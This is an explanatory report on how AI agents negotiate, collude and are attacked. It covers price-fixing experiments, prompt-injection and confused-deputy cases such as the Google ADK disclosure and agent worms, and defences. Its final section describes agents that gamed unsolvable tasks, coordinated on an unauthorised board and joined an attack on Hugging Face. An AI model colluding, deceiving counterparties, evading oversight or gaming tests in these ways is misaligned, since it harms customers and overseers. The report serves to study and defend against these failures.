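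## How agents deal with agents that serve someone else

In the A2A booking described earlier, the main agent told the hotel's agent that the traveller would pay up to $100 a night, and the hotel's agent offered a room for $95. That may have been the usual price, but the traveller can't tell, because the main agent had already revealed how much the hotel could charge.

That message would have been harmless if the agents served the same principal, since a team never does better by withholding information from its own members when messages take no time or resources to send. An agent with a different principal may use what it learns to get a better deal for its own side, and it may knowingly send misleading messages.

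### Why a budget is hard to talk about

Keeping the budget secret has a drawback too, because it can prevent a deal. Suppose a room costs the hotel $50 to provide, and the traveller's limit is equally likely to be $80 or $120. The hotel's agent doesn't know which, and names one price. At $80 it always sells the room and makes $30. At $120 it sells half the time and makes $35 on average, so it asks for $120. Half the time the limit is $80 and there is no deal, even though both sides would have gained from any price between $50 and $80.

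A traveller with a limit of $80 would like to say so, but a traveller with a limit of $120 would also claim a limit of $80, so the hotel's agent has no reason to believe either of them. The agent can ask for more, but then it risks a refusal. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes this trade-off as the essential reason bargaining under uncertainty is inefficient. It also warns that more capable AI may not help by default, because the failure comes from the two sides' incentives, not a lack of skill.

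### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such messages can carry when the two sides' interests only partly agree.

Suppose a tour company's agent knows the fraction of a day, m, that is best for a traveller to spend at a sight. This fraction is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The traveller's agent doesn't know m and has to book a guide for some fraction y. The traveller's loss is (y − m)², and the company's loss is (y − m − b)², where b is the company's bias. With b = 0.1, the company wants every tour to last a tenth of a day longer than is best for the traveller.

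If the traveller's agent believed exact figures, the company's agent would add 0.1 to each of them. The traveller's agent would then learn to subtract 0.1, the company's agent would add more, and so on. A rough report can survive where an exact one can't. Let the company's agent say only "short" or "long", depending on whether m is below or above a cutoff c. The traveller's agent books the middle of the range, which is c/2 for "short" and (1 + c)/2 for "long". The company's agent has no reason to lie if, for a sight exactly at the cutoff, its preferred booking of c + b is halfway between the two:

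c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. If a sight deserves 0.25 of a day, the company would like 0.35. Reporting "short" leads to a booking of 0.15 and reporting "long" leads to one of 0.65, so the company gets closer to what it wants by truthfully reporting "short".

No equilibrium conveys more than this when the bias is 0.1, because three different messages would need a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cutoff disappears and the messages convey nothing. Dean (2017) adds in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores them.

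The average losses show who pays for the distrust:

| | Traveller's average loss | Tour company's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Short" or "long" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Exact, truthful reports | 0 | 0.010 |

The company would be four times better off if it were unable to lie. This result assumes that both sides reason perfectly about each other, which language-model agents don't. An honest agent may reveal more than the theory predicts, and a gullible one may believe more than it should.

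### Making messages worth believing

Agents can avoid the problems of cheap talk by making claims checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of theory in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose an inspector gives every hotel a quietness score from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of hotels at each score, and hotels choose whether to show it. Hotels with a 5 will show theirs. Travellers then assume that a hotel showing nothing scores 2.5 on average, so hotels with a 4 show theirs too. By the same reasoning, the 3s and then the 2s show theirs, and only the 1s stay silent.

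This works only if travellers know that every hotel has a score. It also doesn't help much with the traveller's budget, since no inspector can certify the most someone would pay. For such cases, the Cooperative AI Foundation points to research on conditional disclosure, where an agent reveals a private fact only if guaranteed that doing so won't leave it worse off. The foundation thinks this may be easier for software agents than for people, because others can inspect the agents' code.

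Commitments instead reduce what an agent can gain by lying. If the tour company has to refund unused hours, its agent gains little by overselling them. Agents could make such commitments with electronic transfers or smart contracts (programs that pay out automatically when a condition holds), according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of a paper by Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues also propose ways to reverse a transaction after an agent malfunctions, but concede that people might then supervise their agents less carefully.

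Reputation can also keep an agent honest. If a hotel's agent gains $20 by misleading a client once, but loses $5 of profit on each later booking the client would have made, lying pays only if the agent expects fewer than four more bookings. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive to mislead a one-time visitor to Beijing, unless other clients would hear about it. The client must also be able to recognise the hotel's agent next time, which requires some proof of identity.

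### A market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how agents cope with these problems. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and contractors in another. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one.

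The customer's benefit was V × F − P, where V was the value of the order, set at twice the average price of the items, F was 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P was the price. So if the customer required live music and the agent bought a cheap meal at a place without it, the customer lost the whole price.

Agents got better results by talking to the businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total benefit possible when the directory returned the three best matches. Even when agents had to write their own searches, the leading models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities.

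As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning effort) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, even when they found many more.

They also tended to take the first offer, between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so least often, accepting the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third's in 13%. This doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good. But a hotel whose agent offers $100 after one second could beat a hotel whose agent offers $85 after five, and hotels would then have more reason to invest in faster replies than in better rooms. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit partly explains why longer lists led to worse results.

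Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents by putting invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator. These are 2025 models, so the differences between tactics are more informative than the scores. The agents also had no memory of past dealings, so businesses that cheated didn't lose later customers.

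### Deals between unequal agents

The two sides of a real deal will often use different models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025, partly to find out whether stronger models would have an advantage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees each received $100. Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and at what price, and Claude agents then did all the negotiating in the office chat system.

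The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. People whose agent ran on Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Sellers with Opus also got $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average deal price of about $22.

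The people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were doing worse. That seems more worrying than the size of the gap, because people who don't know they are doing worse won't switch to a better agent or take over the negotiation. The participants were colleagues trading small items, but a hotel chain's agent might press its advantage much harder.

### What agents reveal about their principals

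A personal agent with access to someone's email, orders and messages has much more information about them than their budget. In September, Hylak (2026) collected examples from users of a personal agent called Instinct for *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* One user had it ask a sister's agent for her Netflix code. Another had it contact a boyfriend's agent to plan a surprise, and that agent texted him.

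These are opposite mistakes. An agent that hands over its principal's password fails to protect its principal. The boyfriend's agent was arguably being loyal, since it told its principal something that concerned him. But anyone who understood surprises would have kept quiet.

Hylak's explanation is that ordinary software security can't separate what an agent should share from what it should keep private. A harness can stop an agent from opening a stranger's order history. But suppose a roommate's agent asks yours whether you have bought dish soap recently, and then asks for the most embarrassing thing you have ever bought. Both answers come from the same order history, but only the first is the roommate's business. The harness could request your permission each time, but Hylak expects people to switch off constant requests, and the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests that those who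 don't will stop reading them. Hylak concludes that the models themselves will have to understand what he calls the social contract.

Even a well-behaved agent can reveal a secret by refusing to answer. If the boyfriend's agent asks whether anything is planned for Friday, and the other agent replies "I can't say" only when something is, the boyfriend's agent can infer that there is a plan. To protect the surprise, an agent would have to refuse such questions even when nothing is planned.

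It is safer for an agent not to have the information at all. Hylak suggests using separate agents for separate parts of life, so that a therapy agent, for example, can't message a co-worker. For the hotel booking, the main agent could ask for a price before naming a limit. The harness could also block any payment above the limit without showing the agent the number, so the agent couldn't leak it.

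### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation gives real or simulated cases of each of its three types of failure.

Its example of *miscoordination*, where agents share a goal but fail to coordinate, is about making way for an ambulance. The foundation's researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

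The foundation defines *conflict* as any outcome in which agents with different goals leave possible gains unclaimed, so the hotel room that goes unsold at $120 counts. Its main example is GovSim, a benchmark in which agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more, but if they all do, the resource collapses. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

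One case of *collusion* comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to economists the foundation cites, margins later rose by 28%, at drivers' expense, in places with two competing stations that had both adopted them.

### Price-fixing, with and without messages

Agents that can talk to each other often fix prices. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with a message channel, and every model tested used it to agree on price floors.

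Such agreements are not binding, so they tend to break. In July 2026 the company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times reports that they could email each other under pseudonyms. According to an extract from TechCrunch in Reece (2026), all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

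If customers always choose the cheapest machine and buy 300 bottles in total, each machine earns $65 by keeping the agreement, while Sol earns $192 by undercutting by a cent. The instructions probably made betrayal more likely, because each model's task was to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi broke 1, but we can't tell which was least reliable without knowing how many agreements each made. Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

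Models may also differ in how readily they start a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed one in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

Taking away the message channel doesn't solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and its own profit, and could write notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not contact each other and were not told to cooperate. The price would be 1.47 under normal competition and 1.92 if a monopolist owned both products.

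GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and a small change in the prompt's wording had a large effect on how far above. Agents instructed to avoid anything that undermined profitability made profits close to a monopolist's. Those reminded that lower prices usually sell more set lower prices, but still above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the first prompt on GPT-5.2, which averaged 1.79.

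In the agents' notes, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again, which led to higher prices. So each agent kept its price up partly because it expected its rival to retaliate if it cut its price. Reputation works through the same mechanism, but here it harms customers.

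A shopkeeper could end up in such an arrangement without knowing it. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it wouldn't.

### Who gains and who pays

In that experiment's demand model, customers' total benefit per round is 25 ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − p))) when both sellers charge a price p. This is about 72 at the competitive price and 33 at the monopoly price, so customers lose 39 if sellers charge the monopoly price. The two sellers together gain only 23. The other 16 is lost because some customers stop buying things that were worth more to them than they cost to make.

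By contrast, if a hotel room costs $50 to provide and is worth $120 to the traveller, a deal creates $70 of value, and the two agents bargain only over how to divide it. Cooperation between rivals can also be good. The agents in GovSim compete for the same fish, and an agreement to catch fewer would help everyone. Whether cooperation is good or bad depends on how it affects people who have no agent in the conversation.

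Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the pricing experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty that grew the longer a seller charged too much, although the agents saw only their reduced profits and not the rule. The third was an extra seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. With the prompt about profitability, the results were:

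| Remedy | Average price | Position (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

(With an extra seller the competitive price itself falls, to about 1.38.)

Changing what the agents earned worked better than telling them to behave, but this evidence is preliminary because it comes from seven runs with one model. A regulator also can't easily add a new competitor to a market. In most of Garra's runs, the prompt that mentioned lower prices produced no collusion to correct, so the effect also varies between models.

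Commitment devices make this harder. A smart contract that stops a tour company from overselling could also have held Sol to its $2.15. Chan and colleagues hope that agents will use these devices for good ends, such as agreeing not to take a risk as long as others don't. Anyone who provides commitment devices will have to decide which agreements the devices may enforce.

### Loyal to the principal, or fair to everyone?

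The simplest answer is that an agent should serve only its principal. The hotel has its own agent, so a traveller's agent that also protects the hotel's profits makes the traveller pay for generosity they didn't choose. The agent's idea of fairness may also differ from the traveller's.

Agents can cause harm even if all of them are perfectly loyal to their users. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well, but if everyone's assistant does it, the restaurants will be fully booked while many of their tables sit empty. Similarly, sellers' agents that keep prices high serve the sellers well but harm buyers.

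Being loyal to a principal also doesn't always mean getting them the most. Gilbert + Tobin imagine two agents choosing a lunch restaurant for two friends, one who prefers Chinese food and one who prefers Italian. The first friend might give way because the other has had a hard time lately, so an agent that insisted on Chinese food every time would serve its principal badly.

A more workable rule is for an agent to pursue its principal's interests but limit the means it uses. It could keep the traveller's budget secret but never invent a rival offer. Fable 5 invented one when it told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Much of this restraint would be in the principal's own interest. In the tour example, the company lost four times as much when the other side couldn't trust its reports. But an agent gets that benefit only if others can tell that it is honest, and until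 then honesty may cost money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception the company had seen in earlier Claude models, but earned less. Honesty may not be the reason, because the model also did worse on a test of spatial reasoning.

A ban on price-fixing is different, because the principals would give up profit and get nothing in return. Neither loyalty nor reputation will produce such a ban, so it has to come from the developers who train the agents or from the law. Courts and prosecutors seem unwilling to let companies blame their software. Air Canada lost a 2024 case in which it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a fare. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, told antitrust lawyers that saying "the model did it" does not count as compliance.

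## How an agent decides whose messages to act on

An agent planning a trip reads hotel offers, reviews and tourist websites, mostly written by people it doesn't work for. It needs to use the information in these texts without following any instructions in them, which is harder for a language model than for ordinary software.

### Instructions and information in one stream

The harness puts the principal's request, tool results and other agents' messages into a single prompt. It labels each part, but the model reads the labels as text too. Developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but the training doesn't always work. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, which makes prompt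 injection possible.

An agent sometimes has to follow instructions that don't come from its principal. If the traveller says "follow the check-in steps in the hotel's email", the agent should act on the email, at least up to a point. It has to work out how much the traveller meant to permit.

Models have become better at resisting planted instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in Magentic Marketplace. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 attempts works. Attempts are also becoming more common. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google researchers who scanned an archive of web pages and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

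A planted instruction can also outlast the conversation. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a test in which researchers emailed malicious instructions to an agent that kept notes about its user. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. If the agent reads them a month later, it may have no sign that a stranger wrote them.

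### Who sent it, what may they ask, and is it true?

An agent that receives a message has to settle who sent it, what the sender is entitled to ask for, and whether the content is true. An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others:

- The hotel's real agent asks for the traveller's full travel history. The sender is genuine but isn't entitled to the information.
- An anonymous review reports that the hotel's lift is broken. The reviewer can't give the agent orders, but the review may well be true, and a traveller with a bad knee would want to know.
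- The traveller tells the agent to book a certain fare because it's refundable, and it isn't. The traveller has every right to give the order, but the agent should point out the mistake first.

Most security technology deals with the sender's identity, which is the easiest of the three to check. Entitlement can be a problem even when the sender's identity is certain. In tests by Wei and colleagues, for example, models dropped promises on the word of an unauthorised colleague.

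### How authority grows along a chain

Suppose three agents handle part of the Beijing trip:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sightseeing agent | Public web pages | Send suggestions to the main agent |
| Main agent | Messages from the traveller and the specialists | Request payments |
| Payment agent | Requests from the main agent | Spend up to $1,000 |

A stranger puts a line on a web page saying that visitors must pay a $300 deposit today to enter a palace. The sightseeing agent reports the deposit as a requirement. The main agent is trying to make the trip succeed, so it requests the payment. The payment agent confirms that the request came from the main agent and that $300 is within the limit, then pays.

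Neither the stranger nor the sightseeing agent had the right to spend the traveller's money. But each agent that received the request treated it as having the authority of the agent that passed it along. The payment agent correctly checked the sender's identity and the amount, but neither check could show where the request originated.

Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a directory that also held a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. A language model can also become a confused deputy if someone sends it a persuasive sentence, rather than the specific file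 name that Hardy's compiler needed.

### The 2026 disclosures

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a weakness in two agents used in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent sorted code changes that anybody could propose, and could do little more than label them and comment. A more powerful agent reviewed code, and only trusted contributors could start it, by posting a comment. But the sorting agent's account had trusted contributor status, so an outsider who could influence its comments could start the reviewing agent and give it instructions.

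Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, tested this on a copy of the set-up. The sorting agent ignored early attempts but complied once the request looked like a routine part of its job. The reviewing agent's credential then allowed Lisichkin to edit other people's comments and approve changes. An attacker could use these permissions to forge a record showing that a contributor had asked for a review and the agent had found no problems.

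Google declined to pay a reward for the report, because a person would still have had to accept the malicious change. It credited Lisichkin and tightened the repository's security. But the weekend after the discovery, Google's developers added another pair of agents with much the same weakness. One agent read public reports and could start the other, which wrote code and had a key to a Google Cloud project. It isn't clear how much damage an attacker could have done with the key.

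Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. It shows how easily a team can create this kind of weakness, since, as Lisichkin points out, a public sorting agent and a restricted reviewing agent are each reasonable by themselves. Researchers found the weakness and Google fixed it, so the case doesn't show that criminals are already using such attacks.

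In a second group of disclosures, the deputies are ordinary programs. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on MCP servers run by Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Each server accepted a web address or similar setting from an agent and contacted it without properly checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server contact systems that outsiders can't reach. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one checked the address against a list of approved sites.

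No agent passed orders to another in these cases, but the flaw makes a successful prompt injection more damaging because the attacker gains the server's access as well as the agent's. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five, had predicted in May that teams that shared no code would make this mistake. The five fixes support his prediction, but we can't tell how common the flaw is without knowing how many servers he examined. Five US federal servers still had unresolved findings in October.

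Mohiuddin's preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), describes scenarios in which an attacker could combine such weaknesses. For example, the attacker could get in through an MCP tool, then use the trust between agents to gain powers available only through A2A. These scenarios seem plausible after the Google case, where the attack also worked by crossing from one trusted part of a system to another.

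### How instructions spread through a network

Microsoft Research attacked one of its own live platforms to see what happens with more agents. Over 100 agents, running on different models and each acting for a person, talked there in forums and direct messages. The researchers used "agent worms", which are messages that get each agent to pass them on. The worms spread across several hops and collected private data as they went.

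Suppose each agent affected by a worm passes the message to k others, and each of those obeys it with probability p. Each affected agent then affects kp more on average. The worm eventually dies out if kp is below 1, but it can keep spreading until it runs out of agents if kp is above 1.

In the earlier test of AECP, another worker carried out the harmful instruction 40% of the time when the team used free-form messages, so p might be roughly 0.4. With two contacts per agent, kp is then 0.8, and a worm would reach five agents on average, including the first. With three contacts, kp is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. This is only an illustration, since making one harmful change to a program isn't the same as passing on a message.

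A forum is more dangerous because every agent may read every post. With 100 readers, a worm can spread even if each agent resists it 98% of the time, because each infected agent then infects two others on average (kp = 2). A model that looks very safe when you test it alone may therefore not be safe enough for a large network.

The AECP figure also doesn't show whether agents obey each other *more* readily than they obey users. To measure that, you would give the same model an identically worded forbidden request from a user and from another agent, and compare how often it refuses. You would also need to vary the other agent's role, since the model may obey an orchestrator more readily than an equal.

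Microsoft's researchers also spread false claims among agents. An attacker could exploit a trusted agent's reputation to get other agents to join in with convincing but invented evidence. An attacker could also take over the process agents used to check each other's claims and make it confirm false ones.

Repetition is dangerous because an agent can mistake it for confirmation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hotel has closed, and an agent is three times as likely to report a closure when the hotel has closed as when it hasn't. One report raises the probability to 25%. Five independent reports raise it to 96%. But if four of the agents are only repeating the first, the probability is still 25%. An agent that counts reports without knowing where they came from will be far too confident.

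### Permissions that don't follow trust

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that all these attacks have a common cause, which they call the trust-authorisation mismatch. A company usually sets an agent's permissions once, during setup, but how far the agent deserves trust changes with everything it reads. For example, permission to read email allows an agent both to summarise meeting notes and to find password-reset links.

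One attempt to prove that fixed permissions can't work starts with an agent whose instructions are to simulate some program and delete all its files if the program ever stops. Anyone who could always predict whether such an agent is safe could also predict whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The proof is correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because a harness can block the deletion or never provide the tool, without predicting whether the agent will try to delete files. The email example is a better argument because the harmful action there is one the agent is allowed to take.

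Shi and colleagues propose that permission should depend on a ratio:

(trust in what the agent believes × trust in what it intends) / risk of the action

Above a high threshold the agent acts alone, below a low one the system refuses, and in between it asks a person. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5 and 1, and trust in the agent's intentions is 0.9. Trust in its beliefs starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3 after it reads an unfamiliar website:

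| Action | Risk | Before the website | After the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for hotels | 0.1 | 8.1, go ahead | 2.7, go ahead |
| Reserve a room that can be cancelled | 0.2 | 4.1, go ahead | 1.4, ask |
| Pay for a non-refundable room | 0.5 | 1.6, go ahead | 0.5, refuse |

This behaves sensibly, but somebody has to supply the numbers. If the agent's model estimates them after reading the website, a well-written attack could raise its own score. It would be safer for the harness to lower the score whenever a stranger's text enters the context, regardless of its content.

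### What each defence leaves open

*Signed agent cards* deal with impersonation, which Kong and colleagues list among the main risks when agents from different organisations work together. A digital signature on an A2A card shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the hotel's agent is competent or honest. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, warns that the card's description can contain a prompt injection, and a signature would only prove who wrote it.

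Unit 42 also warns that an agent can turn malicious after others have come to trust it. An approval can go out of date quickly even when no one has bad intentions. The Next Web reports that PromptArmor, a security firm, tracked 2,517 connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and that 931 of them (37%) changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could.

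*Credentials that name the principal and the scope* also show whom an agent acts for and what it may do. According to *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), A2A agents authenticate each other with signed tokens and with OAuth, a standard that lets someone grant limited access without sharing a password. A good credential for the trip might allow the main agent to pay one named hotel up to $100 for this traveller before 6 pm. The hotel's payment system could then refuse any other payment.

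If a server forwards a credential it received, such as a token, to another service, that service may accept it without knowing who is really making the request. The security firm Bishop Fox calls this the confused deputy problem and says developers of MCP servers are casually reintroducing it. HackerNoon's *Your MCP Agents Can't Prove Who They Are* describes one remedy, in which every request carries the whole chain from user to agent to sub-agent, and each agent adds its own name without replacing the earlier ones.

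Such a chain could have helped in the Google case, since it would have started with an outsider. It wouldn't help with the palace deposit, where the chain runs from the traveller to the main agent to the payment agent, all legitimate. The stranger isn't in the chain because it records only who assigned the work, not which texts influenced it, and nobody delegated anything to the stranger's web page.

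*Permissions that shrink at each handover* limit the damage. If P₀ is what the traveller allows and P₁ to Pₙ are what each agent in the chain may do, a request should be able to use only what they all have in common:

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Without this rule, a request that reaches the last agent can use everything in Pₙ. With the rule, if a main agent that has $1,000 gives a hotel specialist $200, the traveller can lose at most $200 because of anything the specialist reads. The specialist can still spend that money on the wrong room.

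You could make the rule stricter by counting the writer of every text in the agent's context as part of the chain. The palace scam would then fail, because the stranger has no right to spend anything. But every booking by an agent that had looked at a website would fail too. Agents with real powers need some information from untrusted texts to do their job.

*Structured messages* let agents pass on information more safely. If the sightseeing agent can send only a name, a price and a time, and the harness checks each field, the message has little room for a command. AECP stopped the relayed instructions in its test this way. But the price can still be false, and the agent can't report facts the format's designers didn't expect, such as the lack of a lift to the quiet rooms.

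*Human approval for irreversible steps* would give the traveller a chance to notice the palace deposit. But people often approve requests without reading them, and the traveller may know no more about palace deposits than the agent does. The approver's information may also come from the attacker. Google relied on a maintainer to refuse a malicious change, but the forged review in Lisichkin's demonstration was meant to deceive that maintainer. Lisichkin still credits Google's requirement for human review with keeping the repository safe. Human review probably works best when the reviewer examines the change itself rather than the agents' comments about it.

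Someone also has to enforce these rules. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they trust its server. Syed (2026) therefore seems to go too far in the draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, which says that the specification has no binding security requirements. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not follow the current rules. According to Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, the July 2026 version moved much of the enforcement from the protocol to the developers who use it. If so, security will vary a lot from one server to the next.

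### What suspicion costs

Lisichkin advises treating any agent that reads untrusted text as if an attacker might control it. For the Beijing trip, that would mean nearly every agent. If the agents all ignored each other, they would be safe from relayed instructions, but they would book a hotel that closes before the flight lands. In CooperBench, agents often failed because they ignored a partner's messages.

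Checking every message has a drawback too. Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those but flags 1% of honest messages. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings will be about a real attack, and a job with 200 honest messages will have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. People would probably stop reading these warnings, as they do with permission requests.

It is often cheaper to limit what a bad message can do. If acting on an honest message gains b and acting on a malicious one loses h, an agent should act as long as the chance that the message is malicious is below

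b / (b + h)

Suppose a useful tip from another agent saves the traveller $5. If a malicious tip could cost $500, the agent should act only if the chance of malice is below 1%. If tight permissions limit the loss to $10, it can act when that chance is as high as 33%. Tight permissions therefore let the agent cooperate with agents it hardly trusts, even if it gets no better at spotting lies.

Such a low limit won't work for some jobs, because an agent that buys a $900 flight has to be able to spend $900. For those jobs, it helps to tie the payment to one approved booking, as November's flight demonstration did. An instruction hidden on a web page could still affect which flight the agent suggested, but it couldn't redirect the money after the traveller approved the booking.

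## Unauthorised coordination and human oversight of agent messages

Limiting what each agent may do works best when the company running the agents knows which of them can communicate with each other. OpenAI was wrong about those connections in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 of its agents, all meant to work in isolation, found one another on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

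The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. When this section says an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, it is reporting what the agent wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on the same day in August, along with a technical report.

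### From a request for help to a chain of command

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one the agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on a hopeless task kept looking for another way to get a passing score.

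On 8 July one such agent, which I'll call the founder here only as a label, posted a request for ideas.

 Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the early ones were questions and requests, but agents soon spent more of their messages on sharing what they had found. An automatic classification of the traffic from 7 to 13 July gives these totals:

| Type of message | Number |
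|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The agents had no standard like FIPA's, but they quickly invented a similar one. They labelled messages as questions, answers, offers, ideas or urgent alerts, named the sender and often the recipient, and said where to reply. Personal mailboxes took longer to catch on. One agent announced a mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, set up its own because the main board had become crowded. By the next day other agents were copying the idea.

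About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and much more of its budget left. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer learned from the file that it could skip at least one piece of work. An agent's knowledge normally disappears when its run ends, but the board let agents pass it on, and several did so as their budgets ran out.

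The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer, although nobody had given it authority over any of them.

Agents used words such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner" to avoid spoiling each other's work, but some agents ignored holds. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown for objections, and put its own copy in place when none came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then took their silence as consent.

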